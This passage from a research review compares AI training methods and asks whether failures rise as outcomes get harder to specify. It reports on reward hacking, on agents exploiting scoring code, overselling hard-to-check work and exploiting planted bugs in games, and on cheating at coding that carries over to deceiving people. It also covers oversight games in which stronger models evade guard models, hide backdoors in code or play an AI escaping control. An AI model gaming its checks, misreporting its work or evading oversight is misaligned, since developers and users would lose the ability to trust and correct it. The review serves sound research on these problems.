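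DPO can favor answers that nobody has judged because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers that were compared. Suppose half the judges prefer answer A and half prefer B, and nobody has compared either with C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is the same whether the policy gives A and B 50% each or gives them 1% each and C the other 98%. On a moral question that divides people, C could be a reply that no judge would accept.

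Xu and colleagues give an example with a single comparison, in which answer A beats answer B. DPO can minimize its loss by giving A a 10% probability, B 0% and a third answer, C, 90%, even though the reference model gives C zero probability. PPO can't do this, because its penalty for drifting from the reference model also applies to answers outside the comparisons. But if the reference model gave C a small probability, a reward model that greatly overrated C could lead PPO to favor it too.

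When Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on one comparison in an artificial task, all three methods they tested shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. These results support earlier theoretical work suggesting that DPO would make more of its errors on answers unlike any in its fixed data. They did not run RLHF, so it remains open whether DPO exploits flawed comparisons less than RLHF does.

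They also found that a common check, how accurately a DPO policy's implied reward predicts people's choices, had almost no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. The robot experiments showed the same problem with separate reward models.

### Copying answers or learning from outcomes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on two tasks with exact rules. In a card game, a model had to combine four card values to make 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through a city. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model under one set of rules and tested it under another, which the prompt explained. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation test replaced compass directions with instructions such as "left" and "slightly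 right".

| Task under the new rules | Starting model | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card rows show the share of games solved, and the navigation rows show the share of correct steps. Much of the difference, especially in navigation, arises because imitation made the model worse. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the imitation model had in effect memorized which compass direction goes with each phrase. The demonstrations all followed a single set of rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well imitation would do with more varied demonstrations.

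Reinforcement learning also used only one set of rules, so varied training can't explain why it did better. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) offers a possible reason. When models were trained on a new task, imitation and reinforcement learning did about equally well on that task, but reinforcement learning preserved more of what the model could already do. Many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model, while imitation can end up arbitrarily far from it. The paper's experiments with language models and robots support this. In Chu and colleagues' tasks, staying close to the original model may have preserved its ability to read and apply a new rule.

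Chu and colleagues still had to train the model to imitate examples first, so that it would write its answers in a consistent format and reinforcement learning could work.

### One reward for short and long answers

Developers often have a reference answer even when no program can check what the model writes. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested whether it can provide the reward on both kinds of task. The model reads a prompt $p$ and writes out its reasoning $z$. Its reward is then

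$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z),$$

the log-probability that it would go on to give the reference answer $a^*$. Nobody has to judge the model's own answer. The researchers compared this with using the plain probability and with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. They used two sets of mathematics problems with short answers (MATH and DeepScaleR), a set of written proofs, and Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with mostly long answers.

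The table gives results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For proofs and instructions, it reports perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the reference answer, so lower is better. A perplexity of 3 is equivalent to choosing among three equally likely options at each word fragment.

| Task | Original | Imitation | Right-or-wrong reward | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
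|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, correct | 17.1% | 14.4% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepScaleR, correct | 10.1% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 32.4% |
| Proofs, perplexity | 3.62 | 3.04 | | 3.62 | 3.04 |
| Instructions, perplexity | 3.85 | 2.56 | | 4.84 | 2.56 |

On mathematics, all three rewards far outperformed imitation. But the imitation models learned to answer without written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show what they could have learned from worked solutions. The log-probability reward did well only when the model always chose its most likely next word. With random sampling, the model trained on it scored 34.7% on MATH, compared with 41.4% for the one trained on the right-or-wrong reward.

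Probability rewards fail on long answers because the probabilities become too small. At a perplexity of 3, a reference answer of 200 word fragments has a probability of about $10^{-95}$, so improving it has no visible effect on the reward. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward keeps such improvements visible. The logarithm increases by 0.69 when the probability rises from 1% to 2%, but by only 0.02 when it rises from 50% to 51%, while the plain probability increases by 0.01 in both cases. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, likewise observe that ordinary reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong outcomes does not maximize the likelihood of correct answers.

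*RLPR* (2025) uses a version of this reward that averages the probabilities of individual word fragments, because multiplying them made the reward too sensitive to small changes in wording, such as synonyms. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses another version, a log-likelihood reward, because a verdict of right or wrong gives little information about how good the reasoning was.

On proofs and instructions, the log-probability reward only matched imitation, because the model had almost stopped reasoning. Its reasoning on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. On mathematics, the reasoning also shrank at first but later recovered. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the reasoning long by penalizing brevity or drift, performance got worse. They note that Tang and colleagues beat imitation on long answers in 2025 with a related reward, but needed roughly ten times as much training.

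The lack of a verifier may not explain this, because the uncheckable tasks also had much longer answers. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation either, since a proof is either valid or not. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, which makes separate reasoning less useful. They propose testing this with answers of intermediate length. Low perplexity also shows only that a model can predict the reference answer, not that people would like the answers it writes. For advice that people disagree about, using a single reference answer would also mean choosing a side.

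### What each method needs

The table combines these comparisons with the earlier evidence from games, robots and open-ended answers.

| Method | What it needs from the task | Where it leads | How it fails when that is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Competent, consistent demonstrations that cover the situations the system will face | As a starting point for the other methods, and on some tasks where a small model rarely succeeds by itself | It copies the demonstrators' faults, goes astray in unfamiliar situations, or keeps following an old rule |
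| Reward learning | Outputs that a model can learn to judge from limited comparisons, and judges who can see what matters | Summaries and conversation | The policy exploits the reward model's errors, or the reward model gives no advantage over DPO |
| Preference optimization | Comparisons that resemble the answers the model will actually write | Simplicity and cost; it roughly ties with reward learning on very short summaries | Probability moves to answers that nobody compared, including meaningless ones |
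| Verifiable reward | An automatic check that covers the whole outcome, and a model that sometimes succeeds | Board games, mathematics and programming with larger models | The policy exploits whatever the check omits, or has no successes to learn from |
| Likelihood of a reference answer | One good reference answer for each prompt | Short answers, where it matches or beats a right-or-wrong reward without needing a verifier | Good answers that differ from the reference earn no credit; on long answers, training can reduce to imitation |

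## Do failure rates rise as outcomes become harder to specify?

Each training method fails when a task lacks what the method needs, but that doesn't tell us whether failures become more common as outcomes become harder to specify. Three hypotheses fit much of the evidence so far:

- The vagueness hypothesis is that failures become more frequent as outcomes become harder to specify, even between tasks of equal difficulty.
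- The pressure hypothesis is that their frequency depends on how difficult the task is and how strongly training or search optimizes the proxy. Vague tasks may look worse only because they are often harder too.
- The kind hypothesis is that vague and precise tasks fail about equally often, but in different ways.

More than one of these hypotheses can be partly true. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, an incomplete proxy does harm only after enough optimization, so vagueness and pressure both matter. The stress tests of OpenAI's Model Spec favour the vagueness hypothesis, because models broke the spec more often where its guidance seemed unclear. The games with planted shortcuts favour the pressure hypothesis, because most models cheated more on harder versions with the same win condition. Agents tend to exploit scoring code they can see but oversell work that is hard to check,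 which favours the kind hypothesis.

These results come from separate studies that used different models and defined failure differently, so studies that apply one method to several kinds of task allow a fairer comparison. None of those below shows failure rates rising steadily as outcomes become harder to specify, though none was designed to test for this.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

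Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. They had a small language model label examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

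Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old. On 22 language tasks with fixed labels, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, where students had to find the best move, the share of the gap they recovered ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where students had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost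 never more than 20%.

Results were worst on the vaguest task, as the vagueness hypothesis predicts, but they were also worse on chess, which has the most exact outcome of the three, than on the language tasks. Familiarity may explain more of this order than vagueness does. The largest models could already do many of the language tasks after seeing five examples in a prompt, so weak labels only had to bring out an ability they already had. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because the models had read a lot of human-level work before the experiment.

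The measure may also make reward modelling look worse than it is. People disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so even a model trained on correct labels can't predict every choice. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling is 70%. The student has recovered only 10% of the gap, but it is just 9 points below the ceiling. In the example where it recovered half the gap, it was 15 points below.

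Training for too long on flawed labels also did harm. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak, which can only be identified with correct labels, would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. Overtraining therefore did more harm here on the better-specified tasks, perhaps only because students had more accuracy to lose there.

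No simple remedy worked in every setting. Reinforcing the student's own confident answers during training raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap was widest. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess, but in early tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

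### Reward models struggle with rules that a program can check

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tests how often reward models pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows average results for 21 of the highest-scoring models. It leaves out a sixth category, questions with several right answers, because the benchmark scores that category differently.

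| Category | How the developers established the right answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program | 47.0% |
| Mathematics | A majority vote among answers, then a check by hand | 71.7% |
| Factual accuracy | Two AI judges had to agree | 76.7% |
| Safety | Written rubrics, then a check by hand | 92.4% |
| Staying on topic | The wrong answers responded to altered prompts | 92.7% |

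This is nearly the reverse of the order the vagueness hypothesis predicts. A program can find a letter "u" instantly, but a reward model has to detect it while scoring the whole text. Similarly, Swamy and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, a fixed formula, was harder for a reward model to learn than the general quality of a summary. How easily a program can check an outcome is therefore a poor guide to how easily a learned judge can check it.

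The choice of questions also affects the order. Malik and colleagues built the safety questions to be conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do, so the 92.4% mostly reflects undisputed safety questions. Standard reward models barely beat guessing on creative writing, where much of the task is a matter of taste.

An older benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), tests reward models on pairs of answers, so guessing scores 50%. Of its four subjects, nine leading reward models did worst on code and best on safety. One of the best models scored 54.5% on code and 95.7% on safety. It also scored 89.0% on pairs the benchmark classes as easy and 46.6% on those classed as hard, so difficulty mattered about as much as subject.

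### Judges, debates and games

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares two approaches. In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The judges were also language models, mostly weaker than the debaters. The questions came from nine collections, and each had two possible answers.

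Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes similar findings with human judges, who often reached the wrong verdict because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate helped all but the weakest judge do better than answering alone when only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as on questions of mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate helped little or not at all. The benefit therefore depended on what the judge couldn't see. The questions hardly varied in how easily their outcomes could be specified, because every question had an answer key. Kenton and colleagues left out a set of business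 ethics questions because it lacked clearly right and wrong answers.

They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether its choice was right or wrong. Training a model on such verdicts would reinforce its mistakes along with its correct answers. Debate made judges much better at catching a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

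To see why debates failed, the researchers read 24 that had misled their strongest judge, 12 from each of two datasets. In PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 mistakes were logical errors by the judge. In TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out common falsehoods, only one was a logical error, while six arose because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater used a reading that suited its answer.

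The sample is small, but it is the most direct support in these studies for the kind hypothesis. The same judge, using the same method, failed for different reasons when the questions were less exact. The sample can't show which collection produced more failures, because the researchers picked 12 from each.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies four games in which a "guard" model tries to stop an opponent from evading its control. It estimates how often the guard would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher on Chatbot Arena, a gap at which the stronger model wins about 91% of direct comparisons.

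| Game | What decides the result | Guard's estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate: the guard judges two opposing arguments | An answer key | 51.7% |
| Mafia: villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Fixed rules | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: the guard reviews a program for hidden faults | Tests and the guard's verdict | 10.0% |
| Wargames: the guard tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | An AI narrator | 9.4% |

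Debate stands out only because guessing wins 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Results in those games are within about four percentage points of each other, even though fixed rules decide the outcome in one and a narrator's opinion decides it in another. This seems to be evidence against the idea that failure rates rise as outcomes become harder to specify. The evidence is weak because the rates depend on how the designers balanced each game. For example, changing the number of villagers in Mafia could give a different result.

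The rates are also extrapolations. They assume that developers use the best number of oversight steps and that each model that passes a check becomes the guard for a stronger one. The figure for Backdoor Code fits poorly with the games that Engels and colleagues ran, in which even the strongest opponents beat the weakest guards only slightly more than half the time.

Their results support the pressure hypothesis somewhat better, if we count a wide gap in ability as a form of difficulty for the supervisor. The guard's chances of winning generally fell as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, however, more capable opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

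### Consistent errors and random ones

Two models can fail equally often in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running a model on the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose a coding task has two tests. Model A always passes one and always fails the other, while model B passes each of them half the time. Both fail half the tests on average, but A's error is all bias, while B's is half bias and half variance. The researchers define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

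Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice safety questions. The pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so models' tendency to reason for longer on harder questions doesn't fully explain it. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on hard questions was noisy.

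Task length and difficulty can therefore change the kind of failure even when the goal is exact. The study's tasks can't be ranked by how hard their outcomes are to specify, because nearly all of them had definite targets. Measuring bias requires a target, so when the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could still measure how much the answers varied, but not how far they were from what anyone wanted.

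Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what developers intended. They expect more capable models to have less variance and a smaller first gap, so errors in the objective would become the main source of failure. If so, capable models would fail fairly consistently on badly specified tasks. This prediction is a version of the kind hypothesis, but their experiments didn't test it.

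The distinction matters in practice because averaging the answers from ten attempts cuts variance to about a tenth but leaves bias unchanged. Developers could use averaging to correct random mistakes, but a model trained on the wrong objective would give the same wrong answer more reliably.

### Why pooled failure rates mislead

A reported failure rate combines how often a system fails with how often someone notices:

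$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{chance of noticing a failure}.$$

Suppose a system fails on 10% of precise tasks and tests catch 95% of those failures. The measured failure rate is 9.5%. If it fails on 30% of vague tasks and reviewers catch 20% of those failures, the measured rate is 6%. The system fails three times as often on the vague tasks but appears to do better on them.

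If reviewers also wrongly flag 5% of good outputs on both kinds of task, the measured rates become 14% and 9.5%. The rates are still in the wrong order, and more than a third of the reported failures on vague tasks are good outputs.

The chance that a judge notices an error can also change during training. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. If 40% of all answers were wrong before and after training, judges would have caught errors in 23.6% of answers before and 14% after. The model would seem to have improved, although it made just as many mistakes. That experiment had serious flaws, so its numbers only illustrate the effect.

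Keeping better records of training doesn't solve this. Moya and colleagues proved that the record can't show whether any accepted outputs are wrong. Even developers who know that some are wrong need information from outside the record to reliably identify which ones.

One way to estimate the true failure rate is to have experts audit outputs that passed review. Suppose reviewers flag 6% of outputs, all correctly, and experts then find faults in a quarter of a random sample of the remaining 94%. The true failure rate is about 30%. This method works for code or medical facts, but experts can't use it to settle the failure rate for moral advice when they disagree about what good advice is.

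Another approach is to plant opportunities to fail, as Roth and colleagues did in their text games, although this detects only the planted kinds of cheating. A benchmark with a different mix of shortcuts could also give the same models a very different overall failure rate. Twelve models exploited a planted bug in an average of 34.8% of runs, but edited an opponent's prompt in only 3.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file, yet it exploited bugs in 28% of runs.

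### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

Even with perfect detection, comparisons between existing studies would have other problems:

| Confound | How it distorts the comparison |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | Vague tasks are often longer and harder, so an effect of difficulty can look like an effect of vagueness |
| Optimization | Developers can train much longer against a program than against paid judges, so precise tasks may get more pressure |
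| Access | An agent that can reach its scoring code can cheat in ways that a chatbot can't |
| Chance level | Guessing is right half the time in a debate but almost never wins a game of Mafia |
| Denominator | Some studies count failures among all runs, and others only among successful ones |
| Ambiguity | The Model Spec stress tests counted ambiguous verdicts as failures |
| Selection | Benchmark developers tend to remove questions without agreed answers |

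A better experiment would start with fully specified tasks and leave part of the specification out of the training reward. For example, researchers could write coding tasks with 20 requirements and a reliable test for each. The instructions would list all 20, but the reward would check 20, 15, 10 or 5 of them. After training, researchers would score the results with all 20 tests, so very few failures would go unnoticed.

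The instructions should stay complete because leaving out a requirement would also make the task harder. In SWE-Gym, one missing sentence made a task look impossible.

The researchers would repeat this at three levels of difficulty and three amounts of training. If the vagueness hypothesis is right, failures should rise as the reward checks fewer requirements, whatever the difficulty or amount of training. If the pressure hypothesis is right, difficulty and training should matter much more than the number of requirements checked. If the kind hypothesis is right, the total number of failures should stay about the same while the kind of failure changes, for instance from honest mistakes to skipped requirements that the agent reports as complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests a combination, in which unchecked requirements matter little after light training but a lot after heavy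 training.

This design has 36 conditions. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 15% one would take about 700 runs per condition, or roughly 25,000 runs for one training method. Each condition would also need several separately trained models, because runs of a single model share its tendencies.

The experiment would cover only requirements that someone can write down. To study disagreement, researchers could make simulated judges split 60:40 on some requirements. They would still have to decide what counts as a failure when the judges disagree, the same problem developers face with moral advice.

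### Will progress stay on the checkable side?

Wei argues that AI learns tasks in proportion to how easy they are to check. This would produce a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much more capable at tasks that are easy to check. Wei also expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that meets all five conditions for verifiability. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 fits the general prediction, although a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so the problem doesn't meet the condition that solutions can be ranked.

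Part of Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Wei's claim also covers only how easily models learn, not whether they learn what developers intended.

Developers can change how easy a task is to check. Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance makes each later check much quicker. Rubrics are an attempt to do this for open-ended answers, with the limits seen in the medical experiments.

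Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A growing gap would not show that failures are becoming more common on open-ended tasks, because a model could improve at both kinds of task but faster at verifiable ones such as mathematics.

Gains on checkable tasks might also carry over to open-ended ones. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that developers build a reasoning model by taking a model that imitates text and training it on problems with reinforcement learning. If this teaches general skills, such as planning or checking one's own work, it should help with open-ended tasks too. The weak-to-strong experiments offer some indirect support, because strong students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Larger students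 also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. But the students gained least on reward modelling, the vaguest of the three tasks.

*RewardBench 2* gives a small hint in the other direction. Two Gemini 2.5 models, which reason before they answer, scored highest in the table on mathematics (89.8% and 85.2%) and lowest on recognizing which answer stayed on topic (80.5% and 84.1%). However, developers had trained most of the other models specifically to judge answers, which may explain the difference.

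Bad behavior can also carry over between tasks. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' comparison, it carried over from reasoning problems to customer service, and in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, from cheating at coding to deceiving people. Training on checkable tasks could therefore make a model both more capable and less trustworthy on open-ended ones.
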